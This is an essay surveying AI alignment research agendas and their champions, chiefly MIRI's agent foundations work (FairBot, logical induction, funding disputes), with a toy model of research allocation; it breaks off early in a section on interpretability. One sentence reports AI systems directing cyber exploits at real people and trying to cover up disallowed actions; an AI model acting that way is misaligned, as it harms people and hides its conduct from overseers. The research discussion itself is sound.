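# Champions of AI alignment research agendas: what their persistence achieved and what it cost

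## Why a researcher's persistence can help or harm a field

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Most work on it belongs to a research agenda, which is a line of research with its own central problem, methods and account of how success would make AI safer.

Some agendas would continue no matter who left them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual inventory of the field, estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", improving today's models by correcting their outputs. Most of the AI industry pays for that work. Other agendas never had such funding and lasted because of a champion, a person or small group whose continued commitment keeps an agenda staffed, funded and argued for. It is unclear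 whether the field gained from that commitment, since the same people and money could have gone to other work.

### Four agendas and their champions

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what it means for a system to reason, choose and pursue goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Nate Soares later led it. They kept work on agent foundations going there for about a decade before MIRI ended the agenda.

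Ambitious mechanistic interpretability aims to explain a neural network's behaviour almost completely in terms of the computations inside it. Its best-known champion is Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved much of its effort to nearer-term safety uses, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

Debate is an oversight method in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge and developers train them on the judge's verdict. Geoffrey Irving proposed it with colleagues at OpenAI in 2018 and has kept working on the problem through several changes of employer, most recently as chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution.

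Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows instead of what a human would believe. Paul Christiano made it the first big project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose researchers now work on a problem that grew out of ELK. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes this work, in which they try to estimate from a trained model's structure how often the model would do something rare and catastrophic.

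### Why early judgement is difficult

Alignment researchers worry most about systems that would outperform people at nearly everything. Nobody has built one yet, so results on present models are only partial evidence about them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about later ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. An agenda can therefore look good on every available model and fail on the first system that outperforms people, or look useless for years and then turn out to be needed.

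Alignment researchers now get somewhat better feedback on their work. Lindsey recounts that by December 2026, Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Incidents like these give interpretability researchers something concrete to explain, and investigators can find out fairly soon whether the explanation is useful, but theorists of rational agency learn much less from them.

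In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes what he calls normal science, where researchers can check a claim by experiment or formal proof, from conceptual research, where they can only think the question through. He judges humanity's record of reaching agreement in the second way to be much weaker. A single agenda can contain both kinds of work. A mathematician can verify a theorem about idealised agents in an afternoon, while the question of whether its definitions fit any real AI system stays open for years. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* applies a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn to agent foundations, where people broadly agree on a cluster of problems but have no shared set of concepts, theories or methods for making progress on them.

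Researchers disagree about what to do in the meantime. The 2026 forum post *PSA* named only a handful of groups working directly on how to align superintelligent systems, and commenters argued about evidence in the replies. One granted that theory without experiments has a poor historical record, but argued that building a superintelligence to test whether it is aligned would kill the experimenters. Another thought that lessons from current models would probably carry over, and estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. This commenter still thought machine learning researchers and policy makers underrate foundational work. *The Field of AI Alignment* makes the harsher complaint, using the old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

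A commenter defending ARC's approach in the *PSA* discussion argued that incremental work looks more exciting as AI improves, because the practical problems come closer. If that is right, a slow agenda will tend to lose people every year even when nothing has gone wrong with it, and it will survive only if someone deliberately keeps working on it.

Years of work have not brought the champions to agreement. Yudkowsky and Irving held a public debate in August 2026, recorded by the forum user gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky said he expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence. Irving held his hand up high, which by the signal they had agreed on meant that he strongly disagreed.

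### Credence and conviction

Researchers can persist with an agenda they doubt will succeed, so persistence is an unreliable sign of confidence, although outsiders often take it as one. Credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, here usually the claim that an agenda will succeed, while conviction is commitment to working on the agenda. Either can be high when the other is low. A researcher may give an idea a one in ten chance and still spend fifteen years on it because success would be very valuable and nobody else is trying. Another may leave an idea alone, despite thinking it will probably work, because plenty of people are already working on it.

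Christiano has reasoned this way about a related question. Henry (2026) reports in *Whatever the Odds* that at the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano declined to put a number on the risk of an AI catastrophe and told the audience that it was plausible enough to prepare for whether they thought the chance was 5% or 90%. He was talking about the danger rather than ARC's odds of success, but his remark shows how a person can be firm about what to work on without settling on a probability.

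Whether a champion expects an agenda to work matters most for newcomers. A student who sees a respected researcher spend a career on an agenda may conclude that the researcher expects it to work, and join for that reason. If the researcher actually thought it was unlikely to work, the student joined because they misjudged the researcher's confidence.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher (1990) argued that a research community should want some of its members to work on approaches they expect to fail. If every chemist picks the method with the best individual chance of success, they all pick the same one, and if it fails they have nothing else. Kitcher was grateful to a "stubborn minority" in the history of science. His examples were Joseph Priestley, who kept trying to save the phlogiston theory of combustion after nearly everyone had dropped it,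 and the geologist Alexander du Toit, who defended continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s against what looked like proof that it was impossible. Kitcher thought the community did well to have both, even though only du Toit turned out to be right, so on this view a holdout's value does not depend on being vindicated.

Kevin Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, used simulations to show that stubborn researchers can help a field if they keep looking at the evidence and eventually give way. In the simulations, groups of scientists repeatedly chose between two methods, one slightly better than the other, and learned about a method only when somebody used it. When everyone saw everyone's results, a misleading early run could turn the whole group away from the better method, and nobody then gathered the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Zollman compares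 this with the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, which most researchers abandoned after a flawed study in 1954, and for which its eventual discoverers won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Either very strong initial opinions or seeing fewer of one another's results protected the group, but with both together, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

### Ten researchers and two agendas

A small calculation shows how the same persistence can help or harm. Suppose ten researchers can each work on agenda A or agenda B, and one agenda's success doesn't affect the other's chances. With n people working on it, A succeeds with probability 0.40 × (1 − 0.5^n), and B with probability 0.10 × (1 − 0.5^n). A's chance of success therefore stays below 40% and B's below 10%, and each additional person halves the remaining gap. Kitcher used a formula of the same form but assumed, for simplicity, that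 the two methods could not both succeed.

The chance of at least one success is one minus the product of the two chances of failure. With eight people on A and two on B, A fails with probability 0.602 and B with probability 0.925. Both fail with probability 0.556, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 44.4%.

| On A | On B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
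| 10 | 0 | 40.0% | 0% | 40.0% |
| 9 | 1 | 39.9% | 5.0% | 42.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 39.8% | 7.5% | 44.4% |
| 6 | 4 | 39.4% | 9.4% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 7 | 35.0% | 9.9% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 8 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 37.0% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Two researchers who hold out on B, the worse agenda, raise the field's chances by more than four percentage points. But a champion who draws eight of the ten researchers to B lowers them to 37.0%, which is worse than if everybody had ignored B. The possible harm is also larger than the possible benefit. Compared with the best split, the field's chances are about five points lower if nobody works on B and 35 points lower if nobody works on A.

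A researcher in this example can choose B without overrating it. The tenth researcher on A, who knows all the numbers, adds 0.04 percentage points to A's chance of success by staying, but could raise the chance of at least one success from 40.0% to 42.9% by moving to B, while still believing that B will probably fail. The same reasoning favors moving for a second, third and fourth colleague, but not for a fifth.

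Ambition has some of the same effect. Kitcher imagined scientists who care only about winning a prize, which everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of getting. In the example, each of ten people on A has about a 4.0% chance of the prize, and one who switched to B alone would have 5%, so one person switches. A second would not, because two people on B would have 3.75% each, against 4.4% for those who stayed on A. Self-interest alone therefore leads one person to work on B, when four would be best. The other three need another reason, such as a funder who wants variety, a sense of duty to the field, or stubbornness.

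These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If B's ceiling were 1% instead of 10%, the two holdouts would raise the field's chances only from 40.0% to 40.3%. People in alignment cannot reliably tell a 1% agenda from a 10% agenda, so they often cannot say whether a given holdout adds four points or almost nothing.

Two of Kitcher's assumptions also need care. The first is that any answer a method delivers is recognisably right or wrong. Alignment researchers do not have that assurance, because an oversight technique that works on weak systems may break on strong ones, and a field could stop looking too early after a false success. The second is that the first person to join a method does the most good, as with B in the table. Kitcher also considered methods that yield little until a critical mass has gathered. On such a method a lone holdout may achieve almost nothing, and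 a laboratory head who can bring several people across at once makes the difference. This is the best case for champions who recruit, but it does not justify recruiting without end, because returns level off after the critical mass as well.

### Three tests and a biased sample

Three questions help to separate useful persistence from the costly kind.

A champion's effect on an agenda depends on whether others would have pursued it without them. If other people were about to take it up, the champion brought it forward by a few years at most. Good evidence includes what happened when the champion left or lost interest, and whether anyone started similar work independently.

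One test of an agenda is whether others used what it produced. Use by people with no loyalty to the agenda counts for more than praise from those inside it. An agenda can pass this test while missing its original goal, if it leaves behind a tool, a concept or a clear proof that some approach cannot work. The table does not account for such by-products, since it treats A and B as having nothing to offer each other.

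The hardest of the three questions is what the persistence displaced, because the answer depends on what people would have done instead. The example has a fixed staff of ten, so everyone who joins B leaves A. Kitcher called the same assumption in his own models unreasonable. If a champion brings eight new people into the field to work on B and all ten stay on A, the chance of at least one success is 45.9% instead of 37.0%. Alignment loses nothing when the new person is a mathematician who would otherwise have worked on number theory, but it loses a good deal when an experienced alignment researcher gives up a better project. In a field with a few hundred people on direct work, a handful of such moves is noticeable.

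Even careful answers rely on a skewed set of cases. People still remember the agendas that lasted, produced something or failed in public, and reasoning from those alone introduces survivorship bias. Suppose twenty champions each back an unlikely idea, two succeed, and fifteen of the eighteen failures leave no trace. A historian would find two successes in five cases and estimate a success rate of 40%, when the true rate is 10%. Inventories of the field correct this only partly. Arb Research deliberately tracks work that did not succeed, but it relies on public material and concedes that it mostly captures work already clear enough to write a paper about. It would probably miss a champion who spent five years on an idea that never reached that point.

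The bias can also make champions look less useful than they are. Some good ideas may have vanished because nobody stood up for them, and those cases would count in favour of champions if anyone could find them. All four agendas lasted long enough to become well known, so they can't show how often persistence succeeds, though they can show how a champion keeps a line of work alive and what the drawbacks are.

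## Agent foundations at MIRI, from founding bet to closure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. They wanted to speed up AI development, assuming that an AI more intelligent than people would also be more moral. Yudkowsky soon concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI describes its work from about 2006 to 2012 as mostly community building. It made agent foundations its main focus in 2013.

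### The case for theory first

Nate Soares explained the reasoning in a 2015 MIRI post during the institute's summer fundraiser. He thought smarter-than-human AI would need extensive testing, but that testing could not be enough, because a powerful search often reaches its goal by a route the designers never considered. His example was a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. One resulting design ignored the built-in capacitors and used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless the simulation included radio.

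Nobody had a smarter-than-human machine to study, so MIRI chose its problems by asking what would remain unsolved even if alignment were far simpler. It then kept the problems that mathematicians could already work on, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to address, and that people could not safely leave to a machine.

Soares illustrated the question with a programmer who has a computer the size of Jupiter, some robotic factories and a single goal, to make as much diamond as possible. Computer scientists know how to solve many problems by brute force on such a machine. One such brute-force program treats every possible piece of software, up to some size, as a hypothesis about what produces its observations. It discards the hypotheses that contradict its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and takes the actions they predict will earn the highest score.

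That method needs a score from outside, and nobody supplies one for diamond. The program would have to search its own model of the world for carbon atoms and count the bonds between them, but if the model is an arbitrary piece of software, nothing in it labels where the atoms are represented. The goal also has to still apply when the model changes, such as when the program learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Unlimited computing power does not help with these problems, which Soares took as a sign that some basic concepts were missing.

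He compared the situation with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. Claude Shannon showed in 1950 how a program could play perfectly given enough computing power, but nearly another half-century passed before a practical program beat the world champion. That program did not run Shannon's full search, but its builders needed the idea of a game tree. MIRI hoped to supply ideas of this kind and did not expect anyone to run its algorithms.

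The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* applied the same reasoning to the choice of topics. Of the three challenges it described, designing an agent that reliably pursues some set of objectives offered the most questions that researchers could tackle right away, and work on the objectives themselves could come later.

Soares acknowledged that the argument relied on a controversial claim, that solving the simplified problems would help with real systems whatever their design. He supported it by citing Shannon's work on chess, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church's on computation, and Andrey Kolmogorov's on probability. These are all successes, so they are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

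### Programs that cooperate by proof

One of MIRI's best-known results concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but either player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Game theorists therefore generally expect two rational players who play only once to defect.

The outcome can change when the players are programs that read each other's source code. Game theorists had already described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies get 2 points each, and no other program can take advantage of them. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that merely adding a comment to one copy's code makes the programs defect. Having each program simulate the other also fails, because each then simulates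 the other simulating it, without end.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used proof instead. The paper's program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, in the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

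Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is harder to see, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems they might both defect. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. With □X standing for "the axioms prove X", Löb's theorem states that if the axioms prove "if □X, then X", they also prove X. This is surprising because "if □X, then X" looks like a harmless assurance that any proof of X can be trusted, yet the axioms can prove it only when they already prove X.

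Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument goes as follows.

1. By the way the programs work, □A implies B, and □B implies A.
2. So if the axioms prove both A and B, then A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, so □(A and B) implies "A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B". Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

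The argument does not require the programs to be identical. FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and so do some that use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues credit the main result to Vladimir Slepnev, who had proved it in an unpublished draft.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it misses the points it could gain by defecting. The same paper introduces PrudentBot, which requires a second proof, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but exploits the unconditional cooperator. It must search for the second proof in a slightly stronger system, which adds the axiom that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, it is impossible to prove that FairBot won't find a proof of something false.

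The paper also reports negative results. It tries several definitions of the best possible program of this type and finds obstacles to each. Its idealised programs have unlimited time to look for proofs, although a version that checks only proofs up to a fixed length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. The larger gap is between these programs and the AI systems that companies now build. FairBot can prove facts about its opponent's behaviour because the opponent is a short program with a precise rule. Reading the billions of numbers in a neural network gives no comparable proof of what it will do.

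### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory gives no rules for guessing at mathematical facts that a reasoner has not had time to work out. Suppose someone wants to know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The laws of probability require a person to be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement it follows from, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as certain about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners have to guess until they have done the calculation.

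*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, using an imaginary stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A slow process of deduction proves new theorems each day, and the prices change over time. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose daily trades can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from the market while risking only a limited amount.

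Two invented examples show why this is a demanding test. Suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for every large n. A trader who sells 100 of these shares takes in $15 and pays out about $10, because roughly one digit in ten is a 7. Repeating this forever would bring the trader unlimited profits, so a logical inductor must eventually lower the price to about 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better. Or suppose the reasoner gives a 60% chance that a certain program outputs 0 and a 60% chance that it outputs 1. A trader can sell both shares for $1.20 and pay out at most $1. A logical inductor may make this mistake once, but not in an endless series of similar cases.

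The paper proves that logical inductors exist and gives an algorithm for one. Roughly, the algorithm combines all the efficient traders into a single trading firm and each day sets prices at which the firm can make almost nothing. Many properties that earlier writers had wanted follow from this one criterion:

- The probabilities are consistent in the limit.
- The reasoner notices patterns in mathematics long before deduction confirms them.
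- It learns what its own beliefs are without falling into paradoxes of self-reference.
- It comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which matters for a system that might modify itself.

The guarantees apply only in the long run, which is a serious weakness. Someone could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm wastes computing power and does not decide what to think about, and they called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, calls it a partial solution.

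This was real progress by the standard Soares had set in 2015. It gave researchers their first method, though an impractical one, for a basic kind of reasoning. But a major funder was already asking whether the method would help anyone build a safer AI.

### The sceptics and their money

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published the best-known early criticism, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in 2012. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft and conceded that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about past organisational competence. He thought the rest were mistaken, but acknowledged that the institute had never answered them in clear writing. In a comment on the post, he said the institute was already making comprehensive changes.

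*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. He wrote that Google Maps plans routes far better than he could but does not try to maximise anything. If people could build advanced AI in the same way, a theory of agents would matter much less. Yudkowsky replied in a separate post by treating such a tool as an oracle that makes plans but does not modify itself. The diamond problem arises for this kind of oracle too, since it has to compare possible futures before recommending a plan.

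Developers did later build agents. Karnofsky also came to take the risk seriously, and in 2015 he began funding AI safety through Open Philanthropy, a foundation he helped lead. He later said that his most important evidence in the early years had been MIRI's lack of endorsements from people with relevant expertise.

The programme was small when Open Philanthropy first looked closely at it. In its *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that his next task was to write up a list of open problems, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook. Muehlhauser and two colleagues ran the administration and the research workshops. Paul Christiano was developing an idea about probability and mathematical truth from a November 2012 workshop.

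In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers on agent foundations. Some reviewers found individual papers novel and impressive. Open Philanthropy concluded from the reviews as a whole that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work, though it called this conclusion especially tentative. It gave MIRI $500,000 that year despite its strong stated reservations about the research. Richard Ngo, an agent foundations researcher who used to work at DeepMind, describes much of this grant as payment for the time MIRI had spent answering Open Philanthropy's questions.

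Daniel Dewey, who led the foundation's technical safety work, gave his own view in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that existing theories of ideal agents were unsatisfactory, but he doubted that better theories would help. He could find no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to fix it or design it better. AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfect agent with unlimited computing power, had inspired a few researchers but did not seem to apply to any real system. Advanced AI might also resemble the machine learning of 2017, in which case MIRI's concepts would probably fit it badly.

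Dewey also thought that good basic science should have won over more AI researchers. He thought MIRI's unusual style and position outside academia probably could not explain the lack of interest, because the reviewers had understood the papers well and other MIRI topics had found supporters at universities, including corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or shut down a system.

From these points he estimated a chance of about 20% that mature work on agent foundations would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, if people did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he saw a more promising option, training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He took much of that idea from Christiano, who had also worked on the FairBot paper.

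Even at odds of one in ten, Dewey wanted the work to continue, because few others would pay for it and continuing it was a way to find out whether he was wrong. He thought MIRI was about the right size for this purpose and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. His reasoning is close to Kitcher's argument for keeping a few people on an approach that will probably fail.

Soares answered in the comments that the main danger came from early design choices that look small but are very hard to undo. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language stores text, which still causes security flaws. He did not think an AI had to be provably safe before anyone ran it. MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any realistic reasoner has to deal with it. Soares did not expect each theoretical problem to match one particular way for AI to go wrong, but he thought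 people who understood such reasoning would be better able to deal with many different failures.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017. By Ngo's count, the foundation gave almost $10 million to university groups that year and $30 million to OpenAI, so MIRI received less than a tenth of the total.

Dewey's forecast about the technology has held up well. The leading systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, and the most widely used alignment method is training on human feedback. That supports his doubts about whether MIRI's theory would apply in time, but it does not show that training on feedback will be enough for systems much more capable than people, the case MIRI cared about.

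### Would more money have built an AI?

In a series of posts about the history of the field, Ngo argued in 2026 that Open Philanthropy had made a serious mistake. He said that MIRI had seen the danger years before nearly everyone else, and that a funder willing to take risks should have given it more money than it could use. He thought the foundation had mostly rewarded prestige.

Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory belongs to the same tradition as MIRI's, objected that Ngo had left out MIRI's own bad judgement. He wrote that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving Friendly AI itself, with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. More money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have paid for that attempt.

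Ngo asked for evidence that the plan still stood in 2016. Wei Dai pointed to statements from around 2013 and said he could not find a clear retraction until much later. He also reported that Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017 who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, had told him some time after 2016 that the organisation was looking for people to join a determined attempt at artificial general intelligence. According to a later comment, by 2016 MIRI was moving away from its original idea of an AI that would act on humanity's behalf in general, and towards a more limited system that could carry out a single decisive task.

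The evidence does not settle the question. Soares wrote in a 2015 post that MIRI was doing technical research so that the programmers of a future AI would have the tools they need, but he did not say who those programmers would be. In its history, MIRI describes its work from 2017 to 2020 as engineering-heavy alignment research. A limited AI for one decisive task would still have been very powerful, so the change of aim does not fully answer Wei Dai.

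Ngo replied that even if the plan still stood, it would have failed gracefully, because MIRI would not have built anything until it had completed the first step, solving agent foundations. He contrasted this with spending large sums on systems that nobody understood. His defence is reasonable for the published work, since MIRI never finished that first step. But from 2017 MIRI focused mainly on other research, most of which it kept private.

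### Secret research and the end of the team

MIRI decided to keep its research private by default because it feared that some results would help others build dangerous AI sooner. From 2017 it worked mainly on engineering-heavy projects that it hardly described in public. The agent foundations team continued alongside these projects and published more. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote *Embedded Agency*, a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

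The new projects did not last long. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI was looking for other plans. In an Effective Altruism Forum exchange that ran into early 2026, a MIRI employee said the push had produced essentially nothing but still thought it had been the right bet.

People outside MIRI have no good way to assess either of those judgements. Open Philanthropy's reviewers could read five papers in 2016 and explain what they thought was missing, and Soares could answer Dewey point by point because both were discussing published work. No one could do the same for the engineering projects. If the central idea was mistaken, other researchers may not recognise it when they come across it. Nobody else can develop it further if it was sound but badly carried out.

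It also made MIRI harder to evaluate as an organisation. A participant in the same forum discussion asked for a list of recent outputs and what each had cost, and suggested describing the secret projects at least in general terms, such as the hours spent on them. The employee replied that MIRI published no such list because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things that each had a small chance of working, without justifying every one, and not because of secrecy. The employee added that MIRI accepted this put some donors off. The questioner pointed out that other charities with changing projects answer such questions.

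Secrecy can benefit a field. In Zollman's simulations, groups that saw fewer of one another's results were less likely to abandon a good method too early. But those groups still learned from the results they did see, whereas MIRI shared very little of what it had learned from its engineering projects.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that his time at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. The idea had always been that if the researchers came up with something good enough, something would happen, but he never knew what. He also thought secret research went more slowly because it lacked the feedback that public work gets, though some at MIRI disagreed.

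MIRI was meanwhile losing hope in technical research as a whole. In 2021 and 2022 it kept the agent foundations team at the same size but did not try to expand it. After the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022, MIRI's leaders found policymakers and the public more willing to listen than they had expected. In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In a poll of most of its researchers that autumn, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence, a short time for a programme that hoped to give the study of agents a mathematical foundation like the one Kolmogorov gave probability.

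Lisa Thiergart, a senior member of staff who managed MIRI's research, dissented in the same strategy update. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium and long term, and suggested using its agent foundations experience to build theoretical frameworks for regulators. Harlan Stewart, who joined the communications team, reported in MIRI's revived newsletter that Soares had moved from chief executive to president as part of the change. The newsletter also mentioned plans for what might be MIRI's first fundraiser since 2019.

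MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter*, dated 14 June, announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about its work yielding significant results in time. Senior staff had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it continue as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds, but decided against both.

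One reader of the newsletter asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would not support the research that a pause is supposed to make time for. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and that he was glad agent foundations existed, but the leadership as a whole did not have enough hope in it. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed his mind after talking to the team. He concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own direction than staying in an organisation that did not believe in their work.

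### After MIRI

Work on the agenda continued after its original champions gave up on it. In August 2024, Demski announced that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same work, so he opened a page on Patreon, a site for small regular donations. Readers told him he was asking for too little, and one soon signed up at $500.

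In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski described his main project as "tiling agents", the question of when an agent that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve properties such as safety. The hard part is trust, because the agent cannot predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do and has to rely on general principles. Demski hoped the same theory would help people decide when they could justifiably trust an AI. Logical induction had addressed one part of the problem by describing a reasoner that learns to trust its own future beliefs.

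Two years later, much of the old team reunited to continue the work at Resolution, the nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving helped to found. Jeremy Gillen, who had also worked at MIRI, announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the members would be Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Their first projects are about what concepts are, when one agent can trust another, and how to improve the foundations of game theory. They plan to hire more experienced researchers, then interns and junior staff.

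Resolution's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). In July 2026, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* described a grant of $108 million, with a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the grant its biggest yet for technical AI safety, according to *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), in Pirate Wires.

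This does not amount to a reversal of the 2017 verdict on agent foundations. In its introductory post, Resolution lists agent foundations as one of many topics, along with debate, learning theory and the study of what models know, and expects that parts of ambitious agendas could be combined with methods for today's language models. The grant announcement does not specify how much of the money will go to agent foundations.

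Gillen thinks that the team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying or stopping the race towards it is generally the higher priority. The team joined Resolution partly to use AI to speed up its research, though Gillen is unsure how much this will help. The team feared that automating alignment research might speed up AI in general, and Gillen wrote that joining was not an endorsement of everything Resolution does.

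Few new results have appeared since the closure, and one of the clearest concerns old work. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have verified the proof of FairBot-style cooperation by machine. This removes any doubt about the proof but does not bring the result closer to applying to neural networks. The Resolution team has mostly announced plans.

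The vocabulary of MIRI's circle may have spread more widely than anything else it produced. Researchers outside MIRI took up corrigibility in the 2010s. The idea that a trained system could end up with goals different from the ones its developers trained it towards is now so familiar that Ngo thinks people forget how new it once was. These ideas came from the same community as the theorems, but researchers can use them without knowing any of the mathematics.

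### Physics of minds, or just good mathematics?

Ngo makes the strongest recent case for the agenda. He believes that science advances when new concepts replace old ones, and that theories of this kind keep working in untested situations, such as aligning a superintelligence. He sees agent foundations as the only part of alignment that consistently aims for such theories, and so the only part he would promote without reservation. He acknowledges a conflict of interest because he now works on it, but he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in the field and took it up only about two years before making this case.

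A sceptical reader replied that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, and that even studying human minds seemed more relevant. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and life before Darwin, but he conceded that some fields stay messy. His examples have the same weakness as those Soares used in 2015, because they are all cases where someone found the simple theory.

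The contributor whom the FairBot paper credits for its main result also wrote in to say that he did not think agent foundations had much connection to aligning the AI systems companies are now developing. To him it was "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. He left it to others to decide whether it deserved money or prestige, and said he was allergic to overselling.

The contributor and Ngo disagree less than it may seem. Ngo is describing what a finished theory could do, while the contributor is describing how the existing results relate to existing systems. The record supports the contributor on that narrower point. Logical induction and FairBot answered the questions they were meant to answer, but no AI developer is known to have used either one to make a deployed system safer.

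Another reader objected that even if the theory succeeded, a real understanding of intelligence might help people build more powerful AI at least as much as it helped them make AI safe. Ngo agreed that this was a deep gap in his argument. He had intuitions about why work on agent foundations favours safety, but had not yet set them out in full. MIRI had earlier stopped publishing in response to the same worry.

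## Ambitious mechanistic interpretability and the split of 2025

MIRI's researchers proved theorems about idealised agents and hoped the results would apply to real systems. Chris Olah instead studied the internal workings of trained neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its developers decide how it learns, but training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the arithmetic does. Nobody can tell from a list of weights why a network behaves as it does.

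### Olah's bet

Olah bet that trained networks consist of parts that people can understand. The basic parts are features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, such as a dog's snout in a picture. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. For instance, detectors for snouts, fur and eyes might feed into a detector for a dog's head.

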